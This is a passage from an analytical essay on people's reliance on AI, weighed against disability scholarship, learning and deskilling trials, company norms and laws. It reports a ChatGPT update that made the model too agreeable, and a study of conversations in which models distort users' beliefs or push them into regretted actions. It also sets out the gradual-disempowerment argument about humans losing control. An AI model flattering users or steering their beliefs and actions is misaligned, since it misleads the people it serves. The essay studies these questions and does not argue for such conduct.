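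Most of the critique doesn't depend on reciprocity between the helper and the person helped. Brisenden's argument is about who controls the help, and Oliver's is about why some people who rely on others end up powerless, so neither would change if the helper were a machine. People already rely on glasses without giving anything back. Reciprocity, or at least a helper who can respond, does matter to claims about the worth of the relationship itself, such as Kittay's about care. An accountant who relies on AI can say that her reliance does her no harm, but she can't use Kittay to show that it enriches her life.

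AI can also end an exchange between people. When the blind woman's friend read her letters, the woman minded the friend's children. Once an app reads the letters, the friend may feel awkward about asking her to babysit. Some people would welcome the change because, as Cynthia Bennett noted, it is hard to stay simply friends with someone you rely on for access. Others have no such exchange to lose. Equal Lives, a British disabled people's organisation, writes that disabled people are more likely than others to seek romantic connections with AI, often because of discrimination or isolation. It describes this as the use of technology to fill a gap where society has failed to provide support. If that is right, telling them to give up the chatbot would not make them less isolated.

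### Skills that people lose or never learn

Unlike the blind woman, the accountant can do the task herself and could lose that ability. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, uses "deskilling" for the loss of a skill that someone has stopped practising. In principle, the person can simply start practising again. A trainee may be worse off, since she may never learn the skill.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial on learning. Nearly a thousand Turkish high school students practised maths with a chatbot much like ChatGPT, a version that gave hints based on teachers' input, or only their textbooks and notes. The plain chatbot raised practice grades by 48% and the hint-giving version by 127%. When the students then took an exam without AI, those who had used the plain chatbot scored 17% worse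 than those who had practised without AI.

Students who used the AI tutor scored about the same on the exam as the control group, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*. The tutor's safeguards prevented most of the harm, but the large improvement in practice grades did not carry over to the exam. Students who used AI also overestimated how much they had learned, which is a problem for anyone who wants to judge reliance by asking users whether they approve of it.

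Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found similar effects in adults within 15 minutes. Participants solved fraction problems, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar, which the researchers then removed without warning. In the first experiment, the AI group solved 57% of the last three problems, compared with 74% for the control group. But the researchers had screened for basic fraction skills using answers that the AI could supply, so weaker participants probably stayed in the AI group. They fixed this in a second experiment with a test beforehand, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the AI group scored 76% and the control group 89%, and the AI group skipped 8% of the questions compared with 1%.

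The drop in performance in the second experiment was mostly among people who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. But participants chose how to use the AI, so those who wanted answers may have been less interested in fractions to begin with. Nobody's pay depended on getting the problems right, and some participants may simply have been annoyed to lose the sidebar. Liu and colleagues also tested people immediately, so the results don't show whether the effect lasts.

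Newer trials over longer periods are more encouraging. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports a trial in which American undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay about it, with or without AI. Those with AI did better on an unaided test straight afterwards, and a smaller gain remained a week later. The gain lasted for students who used the AI as a tutor but faded for those who had it write for them.

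*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial, which covered 7,200 students over three semesters. Each instructor designed AI tools for their own class. Some made tutors that asked questions, and others had students interview simulated clients. Scores in exams without AI rose by 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to a little above the 60th percentile. The estimate is imprecise, and the true effect could be a good deal smaller. The trial also can't show which designs worked, but most instructors made students attempt a problem before they got an answer.

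The trials suggest that people learn less when AI does the practice for them but can learn more when it improves their practice. Other studies are mostly consistent with this. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, people asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once the help was removed. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Signs of AI use were associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those linked to teams for the major international contests, where AI is banned. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no harm after the AI was removed and a modest gain for less educated participants, though participants answered questions only about the task they had just finished.

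It is less certain that people forget skills they already have, and most of the debate concerns one study of colonoscopies. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 Polish endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, at centres that had begun using AI to highlight possible growths. Sánchez reviews the results in *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026). The study compared 1,443 procedures done without AI, some before the centres introduced it and some after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the earlier procedures and 22.4% of the later ones. All the doctors were experts who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The Hospitalist.

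*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects serious doubts that critics have raised about the study. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many growths a doctor finds. The study didn't report how long the doctors spent looking. Detection of advanced growths also didn't fall significantly, although one would expect it to if the doctors had lost skill.

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), then found no lasting loss. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 procedures before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of procedures in the three phases. The less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then found polyps in 36.3% without it, not significantly different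 from their starting rate. Some of them did very few procedures in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work. Any loss may therefore fade once a doctor stops using AI.

### Which skills matter, and to whom

Disability scholars argued that nobody has a duty to do everything unaided, but they never claimed that skills don't matter. The accountant may reasonably stop writing her own emails, just as most people have stopped doing long division. By Anthropic's endorsement test, she loses nothing important if she wouldn't want the skill back on reflection. But that test covers only the user's interests, and when a doctor uses AI during a colonoscopy, the patient also has an interest in what the doctor can do without it.

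The patient's interest doesn't necessarily count against the AI. Suppose detection rises by five percentage points when the AI is running but falls by six points when it isn't, because the doctors have become less skilled. Patients as a group gain if the AI runs for more than about 55% of procedures. A hospital should therefore know how often its system fails, and it may want doctors to practise without it. Hospitals and firms won't always have the right incentive to provide that practice. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models a profit-maximising firm that decides which workers to keep in practice as AI improves, and finds that the decision depends partly on how easily those workers could move elsewhere. A worker who wants to keep a skill for her next job can't assume that her present employer will pay for it.

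Some skills also matter because people need them to learn others. Liu and colleagues defend their choice of fractions on this ground, since a child who never understands them will struggle with algebra, however good the calculator. The accountant also needs to learn bookkeeping so that she can catch the chatbot's mistakes. If she never learns, she will eventually have to trust output that she can't check. The blind woman can't check a reading of her post because of her eyesight and because her bank uses print. The accountant's compelled reliance would be her own doing, or her firm's if it never gave her time to learn.

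None of this applies only to disabled people or only to nondisabled people. One blind participant in Kodandaram and colleagues' study wanted the agent to teach as well as act. The man with ADHD could lose whatever planning skill he has. But the trials compared people who had AI with people who did the exercises alone, whereas he mostly didn't plan at all before he had a chatbot, so it had less practice to displace.

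Nobody yet knows how much AI is reducing or increasing people's skills across a whole society. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that data on everyday AI use show people applying skills they already have, while controlled studies can measure learning only on a small scale.

### When AI becomes a reason to withdraw other help

Even if users lose no skill by relying on AI, it may give other people an excuse to stop helping. Eric Eggert's *Band-aid accessibility* (November 2026) describes an example. Blind people and other disabled users have begun to use AI coding tools to build accessible apps or add missing features to existing ones. Eggert, who reviews websites for accessibility, refuses to blame them. They had spent years asking companies for software that worked with their screen readers, without success, and he has rarely seen the quality as low as in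 2026. Many of them now feel able to solve the problem themselves for the first time.

Suppose a blind man spends a weekend building his own version of his council's parking website. When the council redesigns the site in the spring, his version stops working, so he has to rebuild it and pay for the coding tool again. Sighted drivers pay nothing extra. Eggert calls this kind of burden a "disability tax" and expects it to grow if companies give accessibility a lower priority because users seem to be fixing things themselves.

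Short mentions the curb-cut effect, in which a ramp built for wheelchair users also helps people with prams, suitcases and bicycles. A private fix is less useful to others. The man's parking site, for example, helps only him unless he shares it and keeps it working.

Eggert gives no figures showing that companies have cut back on accessibility because of such fixes, and companies were neglecting it long before AI could write code. The fixes might even put pressure on companies and public bodies to do more. A council can hardly argue that an accessible parking site would be too difficult to build when one resident has built one in a weekend. But that only helps if a regulator or a court is prepared to make the council act.

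Disability activists are generally suspicious of being "left" in the hands of technology, according to *Challenging “The Hands of Technology”* (2022), a study of independent living for people with intellectual disabilities. They want assistance to be subordinate to their own decisions. A robot or an app could meet that standard if the disabled person chose it. A woman with money for 40 hours of assistance a week stays in control if she chooses to spend some of it on a robot that lets her eat alone, but she loses some of that control if her local authority cuts her to 25 hours because she has the robot, even if the robot works perfectly.

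Nondisabled people can lose human help in the same way, though they don't always mind. Six of the 25 instructors in Li and colleagues' trial noticed changes in how students used human support, and one reported fewer emails and fewer visits to office hours. Exam scores still rose. But those instructors had designed the tools and remained available to students, so the trial did not test what happens when a university replaces its tutors with a chatbot.

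### Harmless to each, costly to all

Suppose that the accountant keeps the skills she needs, has a fair contract and could change provider tomorrow, and that the same goes for everyone else. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could still lose control of their society, without any sudden takeover by AI. In outline:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
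2. People keep them in line partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. As AI takes over the work and the thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI may produce more of them.
5. A loss of influence in one system spreads to the others, as when companies turn wealth into political power.
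6. People could end up unable to command resources or affect what happens to them, perhaps permanently.

A government funded by taxes on AI companies' profits has less reason to educate its people and listen to them than one that needs them as taxpayers and soldiers. People might not notice this change, because they could be getting richer at the same time through welfare payments or shares. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment.

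In this argument, institutions no longer depending on people is a greater danger than people coming to depend on AI. Mutual need has protected people, which is a stronger claim for interdependence than most disability scholars make. Disabled people's history offers some evidence for it. On Oliver's account, industrial employers had no use for many disabled workers, and many of them ended up in workhouses and asylums. Yet disabled people later won benefits, assistants and legal rights without becoming indispensable to factories, which counts against the idea that people whose work nobody needs must lose all influence. This is only partly reassuring, because disabled campaigners could appeal to voters and officials in a society that still ran on human work.

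The scenario depends on large assumptions. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such accounts, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while humans lose power. A society whose institutions had stopped working properly might also struggle to keep building data centres. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that the institutions could keep working very efficiently without serving people.

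Liu and colleagues present their experiments as cognitive evidence for gradual disempowerment, but the connection is weak. People could stay as good at fractions as they are now and still lose influence because AI does the work more cheaply, and a population that had forgotten fractions could keep its influence if it kept control of the government.

Small effects can still add up in ways that no individual would notice. If ten million voters got their news through the same assistant, and a slight slant in its summaries changed the vote of one in every 200, then 50,000 people would switch sides, enough to decide a close election. Hardly anyone's life would be different, and each user might be right to find the summaries helpful. Someone who asked the five questions about capture one user at a time would miss this effect.

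This doesn't mean that each person should rely on AI less. If the blind woman gave up her app, governments would depend on their citizens no more than they do now. A firm that kept human bookkeepers on principle might lose its clients to one that used AI. Kulveit and colleagues describe this competitive pressure and concede that nobody has a plausible plan for stopping the process. Any plan would have to act on institutions, for instance by protecting people's power to vote governments out and by sharing the income from AI. Those measures don't require anyone to give up an app like the blind woman's.

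### What the accountant can borrow

The claim that dependence isn't harmful in itself isn't limited to people with impairments, so it covers the accountant as well. The fact that she would be stuck if the chatbot went down doesn't by itself show that she is badly off. The questions about exit, having a say, checking, remedy and interests apply to her provider too. To call her arrangement good, she would also have to show that she and her clients can do without the skills she isn't practising, and that her firm isn't using the chatbot to get rid of people she needs. Even then, she would have shown only that her own reliance is acceptable, not that it would be harmless if everybody did the same.

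A nondisabled accountant who uses a chatbot for calculations can't make the claim to access that disabled people make. If she lost the chatbot, she would lose time and convenience. A blind woman who lost the app that reads her letters to her would lose access to her own mail, though her sighted neighbours could still read theirs. A chatbot that made the accountant try a calculation before it helped might annoy her but still do her good, while an app that asked the blind woman to try reading the letter first would be useless. Both women rely on AI every day, so a company couldn't tell from usage alone which of them it ought to slow down.

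## The rules that AI companies and lawmakers apply to reliance

AI companies have started to slow some users down, and lawmakers have begun to specify when companies must do so. Each of the main norms on reliance treats only a particular kind of reliance as bad. The kinds differ, so a disabled user's reliance can be acceptable under one company's rule and a concern under another's.

### Reliance the user would approve of

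Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values it wants them to have. The constitution tells Claude not to foster reliance on itself when this isn't in a person's genuine interest. It accepts the forms of reliance that "a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn to write it. Claude should act differently if she has said she wants to improve, or if it can reasonably infer that depending on it is bad for her. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support.

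This endorsement test fits the disability scholars' argument well, because it doesn't count needing Claude against anyone. The blind woman would approve of her reading app even after long reflection, and the man with ADHD would probably approve of his timetable. The trainee accountant who wants to learn bookkeeping would get lessons instead of finished accounts. Askell and colleagues also insist that unhelpfulness has downsides. They worry that a model trained to always recommend professional help in emotional conversations might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person it's talking to.

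The test is hard to apply because Claude has to do the reflecting on the user's behalf. John Christman's theory of autonomy also relies on hypothetical reflection, but he only had to define autonomy, while Claude has to apply the test to a stranger mid-conversation. If the user hasn't mentioned their aims, Claude has to guess from its assumptions about similar people. Wohn and colleagues found that models more often advised users to skip social events when the users had disclosed autism. A model with the opposite prejudice might conclude that an autistic man who chats with it every evening would, on reflection, rather be out with friends, even though he may have tried that for years and decided against it.

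OpenAI has a better rule for his case in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage from the October 2026 version about what users would want if they thought harder. The model may tell someone about to send an angry email that they might regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of what they will eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". Askell and colleagues also warn against paternalism and against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, but they make this distinction less clearly. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers and so help little with hard cases.

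The same update made human agency one of the five values behind the Model Spec. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves". "Act for themselves" could mean self-sufficiency, in which case a model might offer to teach the man with ADHD to plan his own day. It could also mean self-direction, in which case the model would write the timetable and show him how it had ranked his tasks. Which meaning a model follows matters more now that OpenAI wants its models to use judgment in situations their instructions don't address, as the company explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.

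### Emotional reliance

In October 2025 OpenAI addressed a narrower concern, emotional reliance on ChatGPT. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a detailed guide for distinguishing it from healthy use. The warning signs include exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a person's real-world relationships, well-being or obligations. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users, and 0.03% of messages, showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people.

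That month OpenAI also added a section called "Respect real-world ties" to its *Model Spec* (2025). Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, quoted in *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*, described it as a way to keep people connected to the wider world and avoid patterns that could encourage isolation or emotional reliance. The section is at "root level", so neither developers nor users can switch it off.

OpenAI is right to look at what an attachment displaces, because hours of use show little. It is not worried about someone who talks to ChatGPT every day and still sees her friends. But OpenAI's phrase "at the expense of" implies that the chatbot caused the loss. A wheelchair user whose friends all live up flights of stairs may have been lonely long before he started using ChatGPT. His messages could look much like those of a man who has stopped answering his friends' calls, though only the second man has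 given up time with friends for the chatbot.

In one of OpenAI's model answers, a user remarks that they like talking to AI more than to real people. ChatGPT thanks them, says it is there to add to what people give them and not to replace it, and praises the way real people can surprise and challenge us. Then it asks what makes these conversations feel easier. A lonely teenager might find all of this kind. A woman who types with her eyes might answer that people walk off before she has finished a sentence. She needs people to give her more time, and praising them doesn't help her, so the model would do better to ask its question first.

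More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI with this work, and they agreed with one another 71–77% of the time on whether a given reply from the model was desirable. Two people tossing coins would agree half the time, so the clinicians shared a standard to some extent but still disagreed about roughly one reply in four. The figure doesn't measure how often they would agree on which users were too dependent, which may well be harder to judge.

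OpenAI also reports that, after its update, the model broke the company's guidelines on emotional reliance about 80% less often. In 507 difficult conversations, experts found 42% fewer undesirable answers from the updated model than from GPT-4o. These results show that the model follows the norm better, but not whether users became less lonely.

### Distorted beliefs, values and actions

The largest study of how AI may disempower its users is *Who's in Charge?*, by researchers at Anthropic, ACS Research and the University of Toronto. It covers 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. To protect privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations. One model screened out plainly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model rated the rest on scales from "none" to "severe" and summarized groups of similar conversations.

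The researchers consider a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that:

1. her beliefs about reality are inaccurate;
2. her value judgments are not authentically her own;
3. her actions don't fit her values.

They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, or pressure her into caring less about it. Or she might be too busy to write to the planners herself, so she sends a comment drafted by the AI that doesn't express her view.

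On this definition, someone can lose a skill without losing any power. The researchers argue that people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS are no worse off, unless they needed the skill to see the world accurately, to know what they value or to act on it. Deferring to someone else isn't necessarily disempowering either, since children defer to their parents and adults sometimes choose to defer. Reliance counts only as an "amplifying factor", a condition that may make disempowerment more likely. The others are attachment, vulnerability and treating the AI as an authority. The definition is therefore much closer to the disability scholars' view than the study's dependence scale is, because the scale reserves its lowest level for people who function normally without access to the AI.

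Users' values are seldom clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They found severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076% of conversations (about one in 1,300). Severe potential for distorted value judgments or actions was rarer, though each appeared in more than one in 10,000. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, appearing in around 8% of them, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

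Signs that the harm had happened were rarer still. Users had apparently adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations. In 0.018%, they had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it because "it wasn't me". The researchers think these are underestimates, since people who never notice the harm don't report it.

They also examined more than 500,000 conversations users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users approved of conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more often than of conversations in general. Approval fell well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values, often because they regretted what they had done. Approval stayed above average when users had come to believe something false.

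That last result complicates the endorsement test. A woman who regrets sending a message can change her mind about relying on Claude to write it, but a man whom Claude has convinced that his neighbours are spying on him may approve of the conversation however long he reflects, because he still holds the false belief. Approval is therefore better evidence about reliance when someone has checked the facts first. The ratings have limits, since people who rate conversations may be unusual, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer. The researchers also acknowledge that users may sometimes simply want to defer.

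This affects what companies build, because they have trained models on users' approval. OpenAI admits in *Optimizing ChatGPT* that a 2025 update had made ChatGPT too agreeable, and says it withdrew the update and changed how it uses feedback. *Who's in Charge?* also reports a test of a preference model, which scores possible answers during training. On 360 invented prompts that invited disempowering answers, picking the answers it scored highest neither reduced such answers nor made them much more common, so a company that wants fewer of them will have to train for that directly.

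The study's ratings have weaknesses too. More than 95% of the AI's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and one level can separate a mild case from a moderate one. Conversations that showed more reliance also showed more potential for disempowerment, but this may partly be because the researchers' definitions of the two overlap. A user is rated "severe" for distorted actions if he outsources many decisions and actions across different parts of his life, which is close to what severe reliance looks like.

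The definition also leaves out the provider's power. The researchers say that even a prisoner can be empowered within his situation if he understands it and acts on his own values. By the same reasoning, a blind woman who knows that the company could close her app tomorrow, and uses it for exactly what she wants, is fully empowered. A study like this could find no disempowerment among users whom a company had captured.

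### What counts as harm in the severe cases

One summary in the study describes severely dependent users who consult Claude compulsively, over 40 to 300 or more exchanges, about medicine, law, parenting, work and getting through the day. The phrases it gives as typical include "my brain cannot hold structure alone" and "should I shower or eat first". These users ask to be told what to do before virtually every action, worry about running out of messages, and dismiss therapy or their families as no help, and some have nobody else to turn to.

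The quotations are illustrative, not verbatim, and the summary combines many people, few of whom may fit all of it. Still, a man with ADHD or a brain injury could say "my brain cannot hold structure alone" as a plain description of his impairment, much as someone else might say that her legs won't hold her up. Every morning, people with such impairments ask support workers questions like the one about the shower, and nobody takes the question as a sign that the support has gone wrong.

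| Feature in the summary | It could describe an access need if | It would suggest harm if |
|---|---|---|
| "My brain cannot hold structure alone" | the user has always struggled to plan and now gets through the day | he planned well enough until recently and has lost confidence since |
| Asking before virtually every action | he wants the steps in order and ignores answers he dislikes | he can't bring himself to go against an answer he thinks is wrong |
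| Hundreds of exchanges about many parts of life | the impairment affects the whole day | the exchanges continue long after he has what he needs |
| Distress about message limits | he will miss meals or work without the tool | he is distressed even when other help is there and works |
| Dismissing therapy and family | he tried them and they didn't help with this problem | they were helping, and he dropped them to spend more time with the AI |
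| Returning after resolving to act alone | other people told him he ought to manage alone | he made the resolution himself and still wants to keep it |

The last feature is the best evidence of harm if the resolution was his own, because then his use of the tool conflicts with what he wants. The summary also mentions a user who can't make a decision and just cries. The distress is real, but it may be why the person came to Claude rather than something Claude caused.

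The worry about message limits is partly a complaint about Anthropic, which sets the limits. If someone needs the tool to get through the day and runs out of messages at noon, a larger allowance would solve the problem.

Most of what separates the middle column from the right-hand one is missing from the conversation. A rater would need to know what the person's life was like before, and whether he now eats regularly and pays his bills. The researchers rated each conversation separately, and they recommend that future studies interview users and follow them over time. Most of the heavily reliant users had some human support with gaps that Claude filled, and for about a quarter, human support was absent, estranged or rejected. That would fit both people with unmet access needs and people who were withdrawing from everyone they knew, so these figures don't distinguish the two columns either.

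### Who gets the false alarms

Suppose a company runs a detector for harmful reliance on 100,000 users, 150 of whom are harmfully reliant. That is 0.15%, the share OpenAI reported for emotional attachment. Suppose also that the detector catches 90% of the true cases and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Both rates are invented, but they would be fairly good for such a vague condition.

The detector catches 135 of the 150. It also flags 1% of the other 99,850 users, which is about 999 people. Only 135 of the 1,134 flags, about 12%, are correct. OpenAI makes the same point in a footnote. It compares its system to a test for a rare disease, which may flag more healthy people than sick ones even if it is highly accurate.

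Now suppose 10,000 of the users are disabled people who use the chatbot as assistive technology. They are no more likely than anyone else to be in trouble, but they use it all day and say they couldn't cope without it, so the detector wrongly flags 5% of them.

| | Users | True cases caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive users | 10,000 | 13.5 | 499 | about 3% |
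| Everyone else | 90,000 | 121.5 | 899 | about 12% |

The assistive users are a tenth of the total but get 36% of the false alarms. About 97% of the detector's flags on them are wrong. If the company runs the detector every week, it will probably flag many of the same people again, because their habits haven't changed.

How much this matters depends on what the company does with a flag. If the chatbot asks how things are going, the 499 people lose a few seconds. If it urges them to do more for themselves, or the company moves them to a different model, they may lose help they need. OpenAI has moved sensitive conversations to what it considers safer models, and some disabled users of GPT-4o said this had left them without support.

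The company can't simply turn the detector off, because some of the 150 may be in serious danger. It could make the detector stricter. If the detector wrongly flagged only 0.1% of people and still caught 135 true cases, 57% of its flags would be correct. In practice, though, a stricter detector would usually miss more true cases. An easier improvement would be to let people explain their use once, without having to name a diagnosis, and have the system remember it. The man with ADHD could tell the chatbot that he wants a timetable every morning and doesn't want encouragement to write his own.

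### Laws on exploitation and companion chatbots

The European Union's AI Act places the wrong in the provider's conduct. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The distortion can be the system's aim or merely its effect, so a company's good intentions are no defence. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

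This rule does not prohibit heavy use or dependence. A blind woman could use her app for everything without raising any question under it. But suppose a lender paid the app's company to have the lender's offers read first and a rival's left out, and she took a ruinous loan as a result. She would have a plausible case, because the company would have used her inability to see the rival's letter.

The ban covers much less than capture does, though. The company could harm her a lot by doubling its price or closing the app, without distorting her behaviour in the sense the Act intends. She is also vulnerable partly because her bank sends print and the market offers her only one good app, so the phrase "due to disability" is open to the objection that Finkelstein's group made in the 1970s. She can complain to a regulator, but the Act itself gives her no right to compensation.

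California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, covers companion chatbots, meaning systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It exempts bots that businesses use only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. Operators must make it clear that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users. When an operator knows that a user is a child, the chatbot must remind them at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 or their actual losses, whichever is greater. New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, requires companions to remind users of all ages every three hours that they aren't talking to a human.

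These laws do sensible things for people in a crisis and for children who may not understand what they are talking to. But hours are a crude measure of reliance. Suppose a disabled teenager types ten words a minute with her eyes. She needs three hours to write 1,800 words, which a classmate who types 40 words a minute could write in 45 minutes. The law would interrupt her four times as often for the same conversation. OpenAI uses a similar pop-up to tell users they have been chatting a while and ask if it's a good time for a break. Users can dismiss it with a click, though clicking takes effort for someone who types with her eyes.

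An earlier version of SB 243 would also have required operators to take reasonable steps to keep their chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do, and from encouraging them to use the chatbot more. Legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill. Utah went further in a 2025 law that covers only mental health chatbots. It restricts companies from selling what users tell the chatbot and from using it to choose which advertisements to show them. The law therefore limits what a company can gain from a user's trust without limiting how much the user can trust the chatbot.

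### What the rules leave providers free to do

The companies' own rules mostly concern how a model should talk to its users. One exception is a section of OpenAI's Model Spec called "No other objectives". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says this section commits the company to optimising the model's responses for users' benefit, and not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. If OpenAI keeps to this, ChatGPT won't offer the man with ADHD one more improvement to a timetable that is already good enough. But the commitment doesn't cover prices or which models stay available. OpenAI also wrote it without its users and can change it without them, so it is more likely to meet Lovett's standard than Pettit's.

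Anthropic's constitution leaves a good deal of power with operators, the businesses that build products on Claude. For example, Askell and colleagues say Claude should simply follow an instruction not to discuss emotionally difficult topics, even if users ask. A business could add that instruction overnight to a product that people had relied on for those conversations. Users would probably at least find out, because in a similar example about an airline, Askell and colleagues expect Claude to tell the customer, as an employee would, that it can't discuss the topic. A user who hears that can look for help elsewhere, unlike the blind woman whose app skips letters without telling her.

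The largest gaps in these rules, by the test for capture, concern users' ability to leave a product and their say in how it changes. None of the rules requires a company to let users take their history to a rival, to consult them before it changes a model, or to give them reasonable notice before it withdraws one. OpenAI could retire GPT-4o with two weeks' notice without breaking any of them.

A norm against reliance can even strengthen a provider's position. A company that wants to retire an expensive model can say, quite possibly sincerely, that some users have become too attached to it. If those users protest, their protests seem to support the company's concern. People who depend on the model for access then find it harder to complain, because the company might treat their complaints as signs of excessive attachment too.

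A company that can detect reliance could also use that information to help its users. If it can identify the people who say they can't function without a model, it knows who will need the most time and help when it withdraws that model. A rule could require the company to give those people six months' notice, a copy of their history and help setting up a replacement. False alarms would do little harm, since people flagged by mistake would just get more notice than they needed.

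## Who should decide which reliance is acceptable

A company that flags harmful reliance on AI could also use the flag to limit a person's messages or push her to manage alone. So it matters who decides whether a person relies on AI too much. This could be the person herself, her relatives and clinicians, the company, the state, or organisations run by disabled people.

### Users who approve of a poor arrangement

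The user usually knows most about her own reliance, and she has to live with the result. The blind woman knows how long she used to wait for her friend and how much she minded the friend seeing her bank balance. People who overrule disabled people for their own good also have a poor record, as the residents of Cowell found. A user's authority to decide is weaker when other people rely on her. A doctor who likes working with AI, for example, has an interest in concluding that his patients don't need his unaided skill.

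The main doubt about letting the user decide is that she may approve of a poor arrangement because she has never had a good one. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference. The social theorist Jon Elster modelled the idea on the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Jessica Begon's *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015) retells an example from the economist Amartya Sen. In 1944, after the Bengal famine, 48.5% of widowers but only 2.5% of widows described their health as ill or indifferent, although more of the widows were malnourished. A government that allocated medical care by complaints would have sent most of it to the men.

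*The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) makes a similar charge about AI. It predicts that people who hand over much of their thinking will find it harder to take back and will feel uneasy without AI. In advanced cases they will come to prefer their dependence, which the paper calls "preference inversion". This may well happen to some people, and the man who now thinks he never cared for singing could be one of them. But the blind woman would also be uneasy without her app, and she also prefers having it. If liking the help counts as a symptom, a contented user cannot defend her reliance by saying that she is happy with it.

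### Khader's account

Serene Khader, the critic of relational autonomy, has a more careful theory. Khader (2009), in *Adaptive Preferences and Procedural Autonomy*, argues against treating adaptive preferences as failures of autonomy, and suggests that identifying them takes a theory of what is good for people. According to a review of her book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, she calls a preference adaptive if it meets three conditions:

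1. It is inconsistent with basic flourishing.
2. The person formed it in conditions that were bad for her flourishing.
3. She might give it up if she examined it and experienced better conditions.

Having an app read one's letters is consistent with a good life, so by the first condition the blind woman's preference isn't adaptive, however poor her other options are. Anyone who suspects that she has settled for too little could use the third condition to test this, by offering her a second good app for a month. If she goes back to the first app, they have a reason to believe her.

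Khader, who writes mainly about poor women in the global South, also warns outsiders against three mistakes. They may assume that someone who makes the best of bad options wants nothing better. They may overlook that she is giving up one good to keep another, or they may mistake an unfamiliar way of living for a deprived one. A company could make all three mistakes about an autistic man who talks to a chatbot every evening. He might go out if the local pub were quieter, he may be saving his energy for work, or he may like his evenings as they are.

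Where a preference really is adaptive, Khader wants public institutions to work out with the person what would help her. She keeps her idea of flourishing vague so that the institution and the person can fill in the details together, but this leaves room for an official's prejudices. Khader admits that people who don't want to flourish are difficult cases for her theory. The reviewer also asks why anyone should call a preference adaptive if the person has chosen sensibly and only her circumstances need to change.

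*The Importance of Disambiguating Adaptive States in Development Theory and Practice* (2020) supports Khader's approach but argues for distinguishing the states that writers call adaptive preferences, because the differences affect how to intervene. A user who believes that no other app can read her bank's layout needs information if she is wrong and a better app if she is right.

### Barnes's reply

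In *The Minority Body*, the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that physical disability does not by itself make a life better or worse. Much of her evidence is what disabled people say about their own lives. Critics answer that disabled people who say they are content have merely adapted to their circumstances. Barnes thinks people make this charge far too readily.

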